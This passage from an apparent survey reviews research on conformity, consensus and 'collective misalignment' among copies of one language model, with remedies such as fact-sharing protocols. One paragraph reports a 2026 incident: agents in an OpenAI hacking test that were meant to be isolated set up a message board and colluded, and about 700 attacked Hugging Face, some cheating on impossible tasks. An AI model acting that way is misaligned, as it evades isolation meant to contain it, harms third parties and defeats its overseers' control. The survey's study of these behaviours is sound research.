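Full consensus requires a stronger majority force because every agent has to agree at the same time. With a majority force of 2, an agent that sees a unanimous group still picks the other label 1.8 percent of the time. If each agent answers once per round, this happens about once every three rounds in a group of 20, so everyone will soon agree at some point. In a group of 1,000, about 18 agents pick the other label in every round, so the group will almost never be unanimous.

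De Marzo and colleagues put the boundary at β = ½ ln N, where β is the majority force and N is the number of agents in the group. At a majority force of 2, the critical group size is about 55, and at that size about one agent per round goes against the majority. The majority force of most models weakened as groups grew, so each model has a group size at which it falls below the boundary.

| Model | Critical group size |
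|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | about 30 |
| GPT-4o | about 80 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | about 1,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | more than 1,000 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still well above the boundary in groups of 1,000, the largest tested. Two weaker models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, never reached consensus in groups of 50.

A group above its critical size can still be very one-sided. With a majority force of 2, the formula predicts that, most of the time, about 98 percent of a population of 1,000 agents will choose the same label. The critical size therefore marks where unanimity becomes unlikely, which may matter little to someone who only needs to know which answer most agents will choose.

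Models that follow the majority only weakly don't seem to do so because they count poorly. When shown a list of 501 letters, almost evenly divided, and asked which letter was more common, GPT-3.5 Turbo was right 80 percent of the time and GPT-4 Turbo 75 percent. Yet when the list showed what the model's "friends" supported, GPT-4 Turbo followed the majority much more strongly than GPT-3.5 Turbo did.

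Models with higher scores on general tests had larger critical sizes. De Marzo and colleagues compare these sizes with Dunbar's number, an estimate that people can maintain about 200 personal relationships, and conclude that the best models coordinate beyond human scale. The comparison is weak because nobody gave people the same task. A thousand people who could each see everyone else's choice might also settle on one label quickly, without maintaining any relationships.

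### When the copies already prefer one side

Real questions rarely have two equally attractive answers. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, repeated the procedure with nine newer models and 100 pairs of opinions, such as "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels". They added a bias, h, to the formula:

P(m) = ½{tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}.

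The bias acts like an extra lead for the opinion the model favours. With h at 0.1, a copy responds as if that opinion's lead were 10 points larger than it is. Suppose the copies favour A by this amount and have a majority force of 2.

| Peers supporting A | Chance that a copy picks A | Support for A then |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | grows |
| 45% | 50% | grows |
| 40% | 40% | stays about the same |
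| 30% | 23% | shrinks |
| 10% | 6% | shrinks |

If more than about 40 percent of a large population supports A at the start, almost all of the copies end up supporting A. If support starts below that, more than 96 percent end up supporting B, even though each copy would choose A 60 percent of the time if its peers were evenly split.

Populations can get stuck in this way only if the majority force is above 1 and the bias is small enough. The largest bias that still allows it is

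√(1 - 1/β) - (1/β) artanh √(1 - 1/β),

where artanh reverses tanh. At a majority force of 2 the limit is about 0.27. Beyond that, the population returns to the side it favours from any starting point.

In experiments mostly with 50 agents, the starting split sometimes affected which position the copies settled on and sometimes did not. When copies of Gemma 3 27B started evenly split between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification", they always settled on gender self-identification. When 70 percent started on biological sex classification, some runs settled on it, and when 90 percent did, virtually all runs did. The same model always settled on renewable energy, whatever the starting split. Copies of Llama 3.1 8B moved towards gender self-identification from every starting split.

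The formula predicted that populations could get stuck on more than 60 percent of the opinion pairs for Gemma, about 60 percent for the Gemini model tested, and 30 percent for GPT-5 mini. To check these predictions, the researchers took 20 pairs for each model and started populations with 95 percent of agents against the model's preference. The formula separated the populations that stayed there from those that returned to the model's preference.

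This is close to the opposite-sides test proposed earlier for small groups. Where the bias is weak, populations move further towards whichever side they start on, as group polarization predicts. On renewable energy, the populations drifted towards the model's own preference regardless of which side they started on.

However, the copies never really held their starting opinions, because an agent had no memory and could not see its own previous answer. The starting split existed only as a list of other agents' opinions in the prompt. Agents replied with only an opinion and no argument, and the researchers turned off the models' extended reasoning or kept it to a minimum. The experiment is good evidence that copies conform to a majority they can see, but it can't show whether a discussion would have persuaded them.

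De Marzo and colleagues use "misalignment" for a population that settles on the opposite of what it would choose from an even split. The outcome need not be harmful or false, and some of the pairs tested were innocuous, such as cats and dogs.

Temporarily adding agents with a fixed opinion can have a lasting effect on the others. When 35 agents that always supported biological sex classification joined 50 ordinary Gemma agents, the ordinary agents switched sides and stayed there after the 35 were removed, but adding 225 agents against renewable energy had no lasting effect. Removing the added agents makes this experiment more informative than the earlier simulations with planted extremists, because only the ordinary copies' responses to each other could then have kept the new majority in place.

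In three of these newer models, the majority force stayed about the same or rose as groups grew from 20 to 500 agents, while the bias tended to shrink. This conflicts with the experiment on meaningless labels, where the majority force weakened. The two experiments used different models and slightly different prompts, and nobody has yet tested which difference matters. Critical group sizes measured on 2024 models may therefore be a poor guide to those of current models.

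### Copies that meet only in pairs

Agents that see the whole population's choices have a clear majority to follow. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) studied copies that see only one partner at a time. They built on a 2025 experiment by Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, in which groups of copies interacting in pairs came to adopt a shared word. The groups favoured some words over others even when individual copies had no preference.

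In each step of the game, the software picks two agents at random, and each chooses one of two words without knowing the other's choice. If the words match, both gain points, and if they differ, both lose a smaller number of points. Each agent then learns what its partner chose and remembers its last five meetings. No agent is told to bring the whole population into agreement.

Every population consisted of copies of one model: QwQ-32B (a Qwen model), Phi-4, GPT-4o or Llama 3.1. To simulate very large populations with less compute, Flint and colleagues listed all 1,365 memories an agent could have and recorded how likely the model was to choose each word given each memory. The simulated agents then drew their choices from these probabilities, and the results closely matched those from running the models directly.

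The researchers chose eleven word pairs on which models tend to be biased, and compared a copy's first choice, made before it had any memories, with the word that populations of 24 settled on. The populations differed from single copies in three ways:

- They magnified a preference. Llama and GPT-4o copies slightly favoured "Mexican" over "American", and their populations settled on "Mexican" more often than the first choices would suggest.
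- They created a preference. Copies with almost no initial preference between "White" and "African" tended to settle on "African".
- They reversed a preference. Copies that at first favoured "straight" over "gay" tended to settle on "gay".

Populations of different models sometimes settled on different words. Single copies of all four models had nearly the same initial preference between "her" and "his", but Qwen and Phi populations settled on "her", while GPT-4o and Llama populations settled on "his".

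A population can come to favor one word even if copies have no initial preference, because they may respond to the two words differently once they have memories. Suppose a copy repeats A 80 percent of the time after a meeting in which both partners chose A, but repeats B only 70 percent of the time after a meeting in which both chose B, switching to A the other 30 percent. If half the population has each memory, the share choosing A next is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 55 percent. Even if 52 percent begin with B, 54 percent choose A next, reversing the initial majority. Testing only a single copy's first choice would not detect this bias.

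Larger populations were more predictable. These are the chances that a GPT-4o population settled on "African" rather than "White".

| Agents | 3 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settled on "African" | 59.9% | 72.0% | 98.1% | 100% |

A few chance choices at the start can decide the result in a small population, but in a large one they tend to cancel out, so even a slight bias toward one option decides the result. For example, if each copy independently picks A with a probability of 55 percent, A gets the majority in 57.5 percent of groups of three, 84 percent of groups of 101 and 99.9 percent of groups of 1,001. Repeated meetings can then turn that majority into a consensus.

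The population size needed to make the result certain varied widely. Llama populations of only two agents settled on the same word in every run when choosing between "short" and "tall", while Qwen populations needed about 10,000 agents to do so with "Black" and "White". Size could also change the kind of bias. Llama's reversal from "straight" to "gay" appeared only in populations of six or more, so tests with fewer copies would miss it.

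Flint and colleagues derived equations for a population of unlimited size to explain why large populations become predictable. For most combinations of model and words, either only the winning word is stable or both words are. When only the winning word is stable, a population that nearly agrees on the other word will drift away from it. When both are stable, the outcome depends on the starting point, and a large population whose agents start with no memories always moves to the winning word. For "less" and "more", neither word was stable in Llama populations, and large ones stayed mixed.

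Only the magnified preferences resemble group polarization. Most populations agreed, which is unsurprising because the game rewards partners for matching. More importantly, the behavior of a single copy or a small group does not reliably predict which word a large population will choose. In a variant where agents also gave short reasons for their choices, populations still developed preferences that single copies lacked, and these preferences grew stronger with population size. The researchers have not yet fully tested whether reversals also occur in this variant.

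### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI test of hacking skills that were meant to be isolated found a way to exchange messages, and many went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board, more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents that joined the attack. Most of the roughly 500 that didn't join can't be counted as dissenters. Over 90 percent of the 533 agents already active on the board when the attack began quickly took part, and many of the others may have stopped running before then. About 95 percent of the agents involved in the attack were copies of one internal OpenAI model, and about 5 percent were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR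 found a sense of group membership in the agents' messages and reasoning, which referred to "peers" and a "collective", and some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. At least one agent refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious. The near-universal participation looks like the majority-following in the experiments, but conformity is only one possible cause. Many of the agents had impossible tasks and the same reason to cheat, some assigned work to others, and an OpenAI researcher noted that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases.

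## Are copies more closed than mixed models or like-minded people?

In the Hugging Face incident, agents that were nearly all copies of one model wrote about themselves as a collective. Such a group could be unusually closed if copies trust each other more than they trust outsiders, share errors that a team of different models would catch, or drop dissenting views that people in a similar discussion would keep. Researchers have tested all three possibilities, mostly in separate experiments.

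### Do models trust their own kind?

In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) tested whether a peer's group label changes how readily a model conforms. They used 12 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and nine sets of questions, ranging from comparing the lengths of lines to multi-step logic. Each model first answered alone. If it was right, it saw the question again in a new conversation, along with scripted answers presented as coming from seven other participants. All seven answers gave the same wrong option without reasons.

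Without labels, the models switched to the wrong answer 13.3 percent of the time. The researchers then told each model which group it belonged to and labelled the participants as members of that group or another.

| Groups | Majority from the model's own group | Majority from the other group |
|---|---|---|
| Blue and green, assigned arbitrarily | 16.4% | 4.2% |
| AI assistants and humans | 17.4% | 11.8% |
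| The model's own family and GPT models | 16.4% | 6.9% |
| Average | 16.7% | 7.6% |

Labeling peers as members of a model's own family comes closest to telling it that they are copies. Conformity rose from 13.3 to 16.4 percent with this label, but the rise was not statistically significant on its own. Ten of the 12 models conformed more to their own family. The main exception was Llama-3.2-3B, which conformed 40.8 percent of the time without labels and less often with any label. The rise is significant when that model is left out, but the researchers singled it out after seeing the results.

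Arbitrary colour labels raised conformity as much as family names did and made models resist outsiders even more, so the effect doesn't require shared weights. A copy that sees only the letter C can't tell whether another copy chose it, so any trust based on identity depends on what the developer writes in the prompt.

Most of the effect disappeared when the models explained their reasoning before answering. They conformed 6.7 percent of the time without labels, 8.1 percent with the own-group label and 5.6 percent with the other-group label. Neither label made a significant difference on average.

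People seem to respond much more strongly to group membership than models do. According to Soffer and colleagues, a 1990 experiment by Dominic Abrams and others found that people went along with an obviously wrong answer 32 percent of the time without group labels, 58 percent when it came from their own group and 8 percent when it came from another group. Belonging to the same group added 26 percentage points for people and about 3.5 for models. The comparison is rough, because only the people answered in public, but it gives no reason to think that copies favor their own group more than people do.

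A more worrying result for groups of copies is that an ally did not help the models resist a wrong majority the way it helped people. In Asch's experiments, a single ally who gave the right answer cut people's conformity from about a third to 5.5 percent. When the models faced a wrong majority from their own group, an ally from the same group barely changed their conformity (16.4 percent), and an ally from the other group raised it to 21.4 percent. Adding one outsider to a group of copies could increase conformity if the prompt labels it as an outsider. When the models reasoned before answering, the outside ally made no significant difference, so this risk may mainly affect systems that answer immediately.

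### The same text under another name

Batra and colleagues tested a different kind of trust, in text that a copy takes to be its own. When a peer disagreed with the copy in a debate, they presented the peer's response as the copy's own and the copy's previous response as the peer's, without changing the wording of either.

Labelling a response as the copy's own multiplied the odds that the copy would prefer that response's answer by about 2.1 for Qwen, 3.0 for Llama and 3.7 for Gemma. For a copy evenly divided between the two answers, this would raise the chance of choosing the relabelled one from 50 percent to 68, 75 and 79 percent respectively. Moving a response to another place in the prompt changed the odds by at most about 3 percent.

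All of these responses came from the same model, so a copy gives another copy's message less weight than it would give the same words under its own name. This fits Tsui's finding that models correct an error more readily when it appears outside their own turn. The protection depends on how the messages are labeled, so a system might lose it by pooling the copies' messages in a shared memory and presenting that memory to each copy as its own earlier work.

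The swap involved no other model, so it can't show whether a copy is influenced more by other copies than by a different model. *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (Becker, Wahle and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison with single models. Llama 3.3, GLM-4.7 Flash and GPT-OSS each wrote false passages supporting wrong answers to questions about facts, common sense and morals. Each model answered the questions after reading passages by all three.

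If models were especially receptive to their own reasoning, their own false passages should have misled them most. When the published results are averaged over the three sets of questions, a false passage lowered a model's accuracy by 33.6 percentage points if that model wrote it and by 31.8 points if another model did. Both averages weight every model equally as a reader and as a writer, so differences in the models' gullibility and persuasiveness cancel out.

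Becker and colleagues identified only one sign of a same-model effect. Llama, usually the hardest model to mislead, lost some of that advantage on passages it had written itself. Paraphrasing those passages showed that Llama was not simply favouring its own wording. These results suggest that unlabelled text from the same model has little special influence, though the effect could be larger in a debate, where a copy reads replies to its own arguments rather than a single passage.

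### Answers the model might have given anyway

Stronger models also conform, and how much depends on what their peers propose. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (Rajasekaran and Vasileiou, 2026) tested six recent models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, on ten sentences with a missing word, such as one about the "_____ destruction of the rainforest". Each model filled each blank 100 times, showing which words it tended to choose.

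The researchers then turned the sentences into multiple-choice questions. In one set, a model chose between its favourite word, an alternative and two words with very different meanings from the favourite. It answered 100 times alone and 100 times after reading that one, two, five or ten other participants had all picked the alternative. These participants had no names, group labels or arguments.

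| Alternative that ten peers chose | Rise in how often the model chose it |
|---|---|
| Another word the model often gave by itself | 49 points |
| A word it never gave, with nearly the same meaning | 30 points |
| A word it never gave, with a partly similar meaning | 24 points |
| A word it never gave, with a very different meaning | 0 points |

A single peer raised the choice of another familiar word by 22 points. The effect grew with each increase up to five peers and then levelled off. With ten peers, it ranged from 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The advantage of familiar words over close synonyms also appeared within the same model and sentence, so the choice of sentences doesn't explain it.

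This could make copies especially closed even without any loyalty between them. Copies with the same prompt usually disagree because random sampling drew different answers from the same model. A copy's peers therefore tend to propose answers it might have given itself, which are the answers models adopt most readily. A person or a different model is more likely to propose something unfamiliar, which may have little effect even if it is right.

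The experiment only partly supports that last inference. The researchers generated words to fit each blank, but every sentence also contains a contrast that narrows down the missing word. A word with a very different meaning may fit that contrast less well, so the models may have been right to ignore it. A better test would use questions whose right answer the model almost never gives, and show the model that answer with and without good reasons.

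### Teams of different models

Before they exchange answers, different models make less similar errors than copies of one model do. *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers* (2026) describes a line of research that expects mixed panels to do better for this reason and because their members can reason in complementary ways. But this advantage helps a debating team only if it lasts through the debate.

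*Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) compared groups of three copies of one model with mixed groups of three. The models were GPT-4o mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and the groups debated for two rounds. The table gives the accuracy of a majority vote before and after the debate.

| Group | Common sense | General knowledge | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three GPT-4o mini | 75.6% → 74.8% | 81.4% → 82.2% | 94.0% → 94.4% |
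| Three Llama | 63.0% → 58.6% | 61.6% → 57.8% | 87.6% → 84.2% |
| Three Mistral | 44.4% → 39.4% | 33.6% → 24.4% | 43.6% → 46.4% |
| One of each | 66.6% → 65.4% | 57.8% → 63.4% | 86.8% → 90.2% |

Debate improved the group with one of each model by 5.6 points on general knowledge and 3.4 points on mathematics, more than it improved any group of copies. But three copies of GPT-4o mini scored higher than this mixed group on every test, with or without debate.

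The other mixed groups did less well. Across all seven mixed groups and three tests, debate lowered accuracy in 15 of 21 comparisons, and the average change over all 21 was a loss of 2.0 points. Among the groups of copies, debate lowered accuracy in six of nine comparisons, and the average change over all nine was a loss of 2.5 points. The three models are equally represented in both averages, so debate was about as harmful in mixed groups as among copies. The largest loss, 12 points on general knowledge, came in a group of one Llama and two Mistral agents.

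Wynn and colleagues found that agents changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse, and that mixed groups often converged on an error. Telling agents that only correct answers would earn a payoff did not significantly reduce the harmful changes. However, the experiment had no control in which agents reconsidered their answers alone, so some of these changes might have occurred without peers. It also used older models of very unequal ability, so it is better evidence that diversity can't make up for weak members than that diversity has no value.

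*M3MAD-Bench* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a wider set of tests. Most mixed teams scored between the worst and best teams of copies. In one debate comparison, the mixed team scored 72.9, the same as the best team of copies, while the worst scored 63.6. In another, the mixed team scored 61.9, compared with 62.6 for the best team of copies and 29.3 for the worst. Mixing models can therefore protect a developer who doesn't know which model is best for a task from choosing a poor one, even if the mix doesn't beat the best model.

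The best result for a mixed team that debated comes from Bertalanič and Fortuna, who combined five copies of Llama with five of Ministral on the difficult arithmetic questions in GSM-Hard. After debate, the mixed team answered 62.0 percent correctly, compared with 39.3 percent for ten Llama copies and 20.7 percent for ten Ministral copies. It also did better than copies of either model that revised their answers alone, so mixing the models did more than undo the harm that debate had done among copies.

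It was also an exception. Bertalanič and Fortuna made eight comparisons, covering both debate and revising alone, and in six of them the mixed team did worse than the better of its two models. A team of Qwen and Llama scored 33.7 percent after debate on the same arithmetic questions, 25 percentage points below the team of Qwen copies. Agents in mixed teams also conformed about as often as copies did. Nobody has explained why mixing helped so much with one pair of models and not with another.

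Fortuna and Bertalanič also had mixed teams debate in their study of estimation. Debate appeared to make these teams worse, but in about a third of the teams, a software fault had shown agents incorrect versions of their peers' numbers. When Fortuna and Bertalanič excluded the affected teams, the evidence of harm disappeared, so they drew no conclusion.

Diversity may help more when models don't talk. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) tested 230 mixed teams of small models on mathematics, general knowledge and common sense. Three models that debated for three rounds did no better than a majority vote among nine separate answers from the same models. In one set of cases, debate raised accuracy by 13.5 points and the vote raised it by 16.4. Votes pooled from different small models also clearly beat the best single model. Results for estimation were less encouraging, as no mixed team significantly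 beat the best team of copies. The difference may arise because a vote can discard scattered wrong answers, while an average of estimates includes every error.

Some evidence also favors mixed discussion. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) describes an earlier round-table experiment in which using models from different families produced the largest gain and debate among copies was not effective. In another experiment, on when a model should decline to answer, weaker models benefited more from other models' feedback than from feedback by the same model under another persona, while the strongest model benefited more from its own. A strong model may have little to gain from weaker critics, even if their errors differ from its own.

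Mixed panels don't necessarily keep more disagreement than panels of copies, either. Dietrich (2026), in *Peer Identity Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Evaluation*, had panels of three agents rate political statements from critical, balanced and charitable points of view. When their first scores differed too much, the agents read each other's scores and reasons and rated the statement again. The mixed panel then reached agreement 61 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent for panels of Claude or GPT copies and 30 percent for Gemini copies.

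Those percentages exclude statements on which a panel agreed at once, and the GPT copies agreed at once far more often than the mixed panel did. Across all runs, the GPT panel ended in agreement about 79 percent of the time and the mixed panel about 73 percent. The study deserves little weight because it covers only 30 statements and the assigned points of view also affected the scores. Still, it shows why researchers need to report agreement both before and after the discussion.

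### Replaying human discussions with copies

A direct comparison with people requires the same task and the same starting positions. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (Shao, 2026) draws on 100 online groups that had discussed the Wason selection task, a logic puzzle. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The group must decide which cards to turn over to check the rule that every card with a vowel has an even number on the back. The right answer is to turn over the vowels and the odd numbers.

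Shao created an agent for each person in a group and gave it that person's answer from before the discussion. The agents then held their own discussion without seeing what the people had said. All the agents ran on DeepSeek V4 Flash, in either chat mode or reasoning mode.

About a fifth of the people never posted a message, and counting their old answers makes human groups look more divided than they were. In the fairest comparison, which covers the 45 groups in which everyone spoke, 51.1 percent of human groups ended in full agreement, compared with 85.2 percent of the groups of copies in chat mode and 95.6 percent in reasoning mode. Shao chose this comparison after seeing the results, but the gaps were almost the same in a different comparison based on the answers people actually submitted in 98 groups.

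A further test on all 100 groups hid the agents' messages from each other, which makes it similar to a reflection control.

| Groups of copies | Chat mode | Reasoning mode |
|---|---|---|
| All agree, messages hidden | 31.0% | 91.0% |
| All agree, messages visible | 87.0% | 100.0% |
| All agree on a wrong answer, messages hidden | 4.7% | 0% |
| All agree on a wrong answer, messages visible | 32.0% | 11.7% |

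In chat mode, most of the agreement came from copies reading what their peers wrote. In reasoning mode, most copies abandoned the human answers they had received and solved the puzzle separately, so they agreed because they had the same ability. In both modes, discussion still made unanimous wrong answers more common.

The reasoning copies may have done so well because they were familiar with the puzzle. When Shao replaced the letters and numbers with words such as "maple" and "lantern", 98.7 percent of the reasoning groups still agreed, but 74.0 percent of all groups agreed on a wrong answer. Shao did not run this test with hidden messages, so the copies may have made the same mistake before they talked. The new wording also made the rule less natural, and no people attempted this version.

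The people kept more dissent, but this did not make them more accurate. Of the 100 human groups in the original experiment, 11 agreed on the right answer and 13 on a wrong one. In chat mode, 54 percent of the groups of copies agreed on the right answer and 32 percent on a wrong one. When unanimous, copies were therefore right more often than people on the familiar puzzle, although they also agreed on a wrong answer more often overall.

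The difference may not extend to opinions. In a much smaller test, with five groups and 20 people discussing the ethics of using AI in hiring, the copies converged less than people did and held on to their assigned opinions more firmly. This test is too small to settle the question, but its result fits the earlier experiments in which agents with firm personas stayed in opposing camps. The people in both of Shao's tests also started with different answers, so the tests measured how much disagreement remains after a discussion, not whether like-minded copies polarize more than like-minded people.

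Copies reached consensus more often than people, but the models in the experiment by Soffer and colleagues followed a wrong majority less often than people usually do. These results are compatible because the experiments differed. Soffer and colleagues used only questions that a model had answered correctly alone, and the model answered them only once after seeing its peers' answers. In Shao's experiment, many copies started with wrong answers that they had not worked out themselves, and they had several rounds to change them.

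### Shared weights and separate lives

Copies differ most clearly from like-minded people in the knowledge they can draw on. Suppose ten people are about to adopt a mistaken view, and each independently has a 10 percent chance of knowing a fact that would correct it. The chance that at least one of them knows it is 1 - 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. If a model did not learn that fact in training, the chance is zero for any number of copies without outside information.

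But if the model knows the fact and mentions it in 10 percent of its answers, ten copies also have a 65 percent chance of bringing it up. Copies are therefore especially closed when the model doesn't know a fact, but not necessarily when it knows the fact and rarely mentions it. Like-minded people can resemble copies more closely if they all get their information from the same newspaper, because their chances of knowing the fact are then no longer independent.

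People also have jobs, relatives and neighbours outside the group, and may hear objections there. The opponents of immigration in Turku, for example, kept becoming more tolerant in the weeks after their discussion. A copy has no later experience of this kind unless a developer supplies it. Web access can partly make up for this, although copies may run the same searches and rely on the same pages.

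A second human group can also help check the first. The groups in Boulder and Colorado Springs leaned in opposite directions, so anyone who compared them would have seen that the issues were disputed. A second group of copies of the same model is likely to repeat the first group's errors, so its agreement adds very little evidence that the first group was right.

These arguments assume that nobody can change the group from outside, which is often true of people but seldom of copies. A developer can stop a discussion, delete it and return every copy to its original state, whereas nobody can make a jury forget what its members said. The reset copies can then answer alone, or start the discussion again with a different speaker first. Resetting them removes any effects of the discussion, but not mistakes that come from the weights.

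Giving copies different evidence can also address those mistakes. Becker and colleagues ran debates among three copies in which only some received a passage supporting the right answer. On common-sense questions, giving the passage to one copy produced 48 to 81 percent of the improvement from giving it to all three. Giving a false passage to one copy caused only 25 to 28 percent of the loss from giving it to all three. This difference between true and false passages was smaller on factual questions, where GLM-4.7 showed none. One well-informed copy can thus help the others, at least when they have no false information of their own.

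Organisers can also brief people, as they did in Turku, but people need time to read and may reject material that threatens a view they care about. They may also lose friends or standing if they change sides. A copy has no evident stake of this kind, and the experiments with group labels suggest that group membership affects its answers less than people's.

One sentence is enough to tell a copy to disagree, but the instruction may have little effect. An instruction to stay in character reduced full agreement in Shao's puzzle groups from 98.7 to 81.7 percent in chat mode, and only from 100 to 96 percent in reasoning mode. A copy that follows such an instruction may still raise an objection that the others left out.

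Copies are therefore probably more closed than like-minded people when they work without outside information on a question their training has left them unable to answer. But they are also easier to open to other views if someone outside the group suspects a problem. Unanimity makes that suspicion less likely, because a developer who mistakes ten matching answers for ten separate judgments has little reason to look further.

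## What makes a group of copies less closed?

A developer who suspects that copies share a mistake can give them new evidence, preserve their disagreements, or combine their answers differently. Only new evidence can correct an error that every copy makes with confidence. The other two methods help only if at least one copy has the right answer or some doubt about the wrong one. Most remedies also need extra computation, which the developer could instead use to generate more separate answers and take a vote.

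### Different facts for different copies

Hidden-profile tasks, which Stasser and Titus devised for human groups, test whether a group can combine what its members separately know. The facts that all members know favour a wrong answer. Each member also knows facts that the others don't, and the right answer becomes clear only when the members put these together.

*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) introduces HiddenBench, a set of 65 such tasks. In one, four agents choose where to go for safety. They all know that West City, across a bridge, has well-supplied hotels, that East Town, through a tunnel, offers shelter, and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. Each agent also knows one fact that the others don't: the river is just below the bridge, a dam upstream is about to release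 water, a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and a fire has stopped the truck. Together, these facts point to the driveway up North Hill.

Across 15 models, agents in groups were right 30.1 percent of the time after discussion, compared with 80.7 percent for single agents that had all the facts. The groups rarely brought up the facts they needed. On 18 of the tasks, the researchers changed how the agents communicated.

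| Procedure | GPT-4.1 | Gemini-2.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| A dedicated agent summarises every round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Exchange facts, then decide | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| Every agent first discloses everything | 92.6% | 98.2% |

In the third procedure, each agent spends two rounds sharing one or two relevant facts and giving a reason why the leading answer may be wrong. It then summarises the strongest evidence and votes. This takes only three turns per agent, so the gain is unlikely to come from longer discussion. In ordinary discussions, GPT-4.1 did worse after 20 rounds than after 15.

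Giving one copy all the documents uses even fewer resources, and it worked much better than ordinary discussion. Splitting documents among copies therefore makes sense mainly when one copy can't hold them all or isn't allowed to see them. The researchers designed these tasks so that the combined facts lead to the right answer. Real documents may be false or irrelevant, although in Becker and colleagues' debates, one false passage usually hurt less than one true passage helped.

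Software can also choose who speaks next. *Consilience* (Babu, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) tests a system in which agents regularly state how likely they think each answer is. The software then uses simple rules to request a challenge, a clarification, new evidence or a contribution from an agent that has said little, much as a facilitator might. Averaged over 12 models, groups decided correctly on 83 percent of HiddenBench tasks with these rules, compared with 26 percent when agents spoke in a fixed order. Accuracy fell most when the requests to quiet agents were removed, and least when the requests to clarify disagreements were removed.

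The system used more computation than the fixed-order groups, because it tries out every possible request before each message and keeps only one result. The two scores may also cover different tasks, since nearly all the system's scores are multiples of 1/45, while the fixed-order scores fit the full set of 65 tasks. But even if the fixed-order groups had solved none of the other 20 tasks, they would have scored less than 40 percent on those 45.

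These experiments varied the facts available but not the tools. Giving one copy a search engine and another a company database should help in the same way, as long as each copy reports what it finds.

### Keeping the first answers

The easiest way to preserve dissent is to have each copy answer before it sees the others' answers, and to save those first answers. Most debates begin this way, so saving the answers takes almost no extra work. Experiments by Choi and colleagues showed that voting on these answers is also a strong alternative to debate.

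The record is useful even if the group goes on to debate. In *From Debate to Decision*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) had three different models debate 4,158 multiple-choice questions. Their published totals show how often each kind of start ended with all three models agreeing on a wrong answer.

| First answers | Questions | Ended in wrong unanimity |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreed | 1,963 | 469 (23.9%) |
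| All the same | 2,195 | 117 (5.3%) |

If a person had checked every unanimous verdict that began with a disagreement, they would have seen 80 percent of the wrong ones and about 39 to 44 percent of the right ones. A developer who saved only the final answers couldn't have told which verdicts began with a disagreement.

The first answers cannot reveal a mistake that every member makes from the start. This is a bigger problem for copies than for the three different models in this experiment, because copies make more similar errors.

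### Making dissent visible

An agent may state the majority's answer during a discussion but give a different one when asked privately. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld*, measured how often this happens by asking agents for a public answer and, separately, for one that no other agent would see. They don't claim that the private answer reveals what a model believes.

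Their mathematical model has three main quantities:

- The withholding rate, c, is how often an agent that disagrees with the majority states the majority's answer anyway.
- The internalization rate, a, is how often an agent that does this also adopts the majority's answer privately.
- The net correction rate, γ, is how much more often open disagreement moves agents towards the right answer than away from it.

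When only a few agents have the right answer, their share of the group is multiplied in each round by roughly

1 - ca + (1 - c)γ.

The share of agents with the right answer grows if c, the fraction of disagreements that agents withhold, is below γ / (γ + a). If a is 0.5 and γ is 0.6, this threshold is about 0.55. Suppose 10 percent of agents start with the right answer. After one round, the share rises to about 11.6 percent if agents withhold 40 percent of their disagreements, and falls to about 8.3 percent if they withhold 70 percent.

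The researchers tested this on a hiring task with groups of five copies. A shared briefing contained three findings favouring the weaker candidate and one favouring the stronger. Including their private findings, most agents had four findings for the weaker candidate and three for the stronger, while better-informed agents had four for the weaker and five for the stronger. In each of three rounds, an agent made a public recommendation and could reveal one private finding.

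Across nine models, agents withheld disagreement less often when told in the prompt that a lone correct dissent was worth more than agreement, and more often when told that the team valued cohesion. The further a group's withholding rate was above its threshold, the less the group gained from discussion. When the experimenters forced agents to withhold every disagreement, the gain almost disappeared. Preventing all withholding raised the gain for GPT-4o mini but not for the three other models in that test, whose public and private answers already matched.

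The gain is measured against a vote on the agents' first answers, which uses five answers rather than the 20 in a full discussion. The extra computation alone is unlikely to explain the gain, because more separate answers would not have given any agent another agent's private findings.

Visible dissent helps little if agents still adopt the majority's answer. Models that reasoned before answering often did adopt it, and they tended to share evidence for their own choice. Turning reasoning off made them gain more from discussion, even though reasoning had reduced conformity in the experiment by Soffer and colleagues. On MuSiQue, a set of questions that require facts from several documents, disagreement moved agents away from right answers more often than towards them, so more disagreement would probably not help there.

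Appointing a dissenter is riskier, because the dissenter opposes the group even when it is right. Li and colleagues told one agent in a group of four to oppose the others. On three tasks, this raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 23.3 to 49.2 percent but lowered Gemini-2.5-Flash's from 88.9 to 30.6 percent. The groups were the same size with and without the dissenter, so extra members do not explain the gain.

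### Varying the perspective within one model

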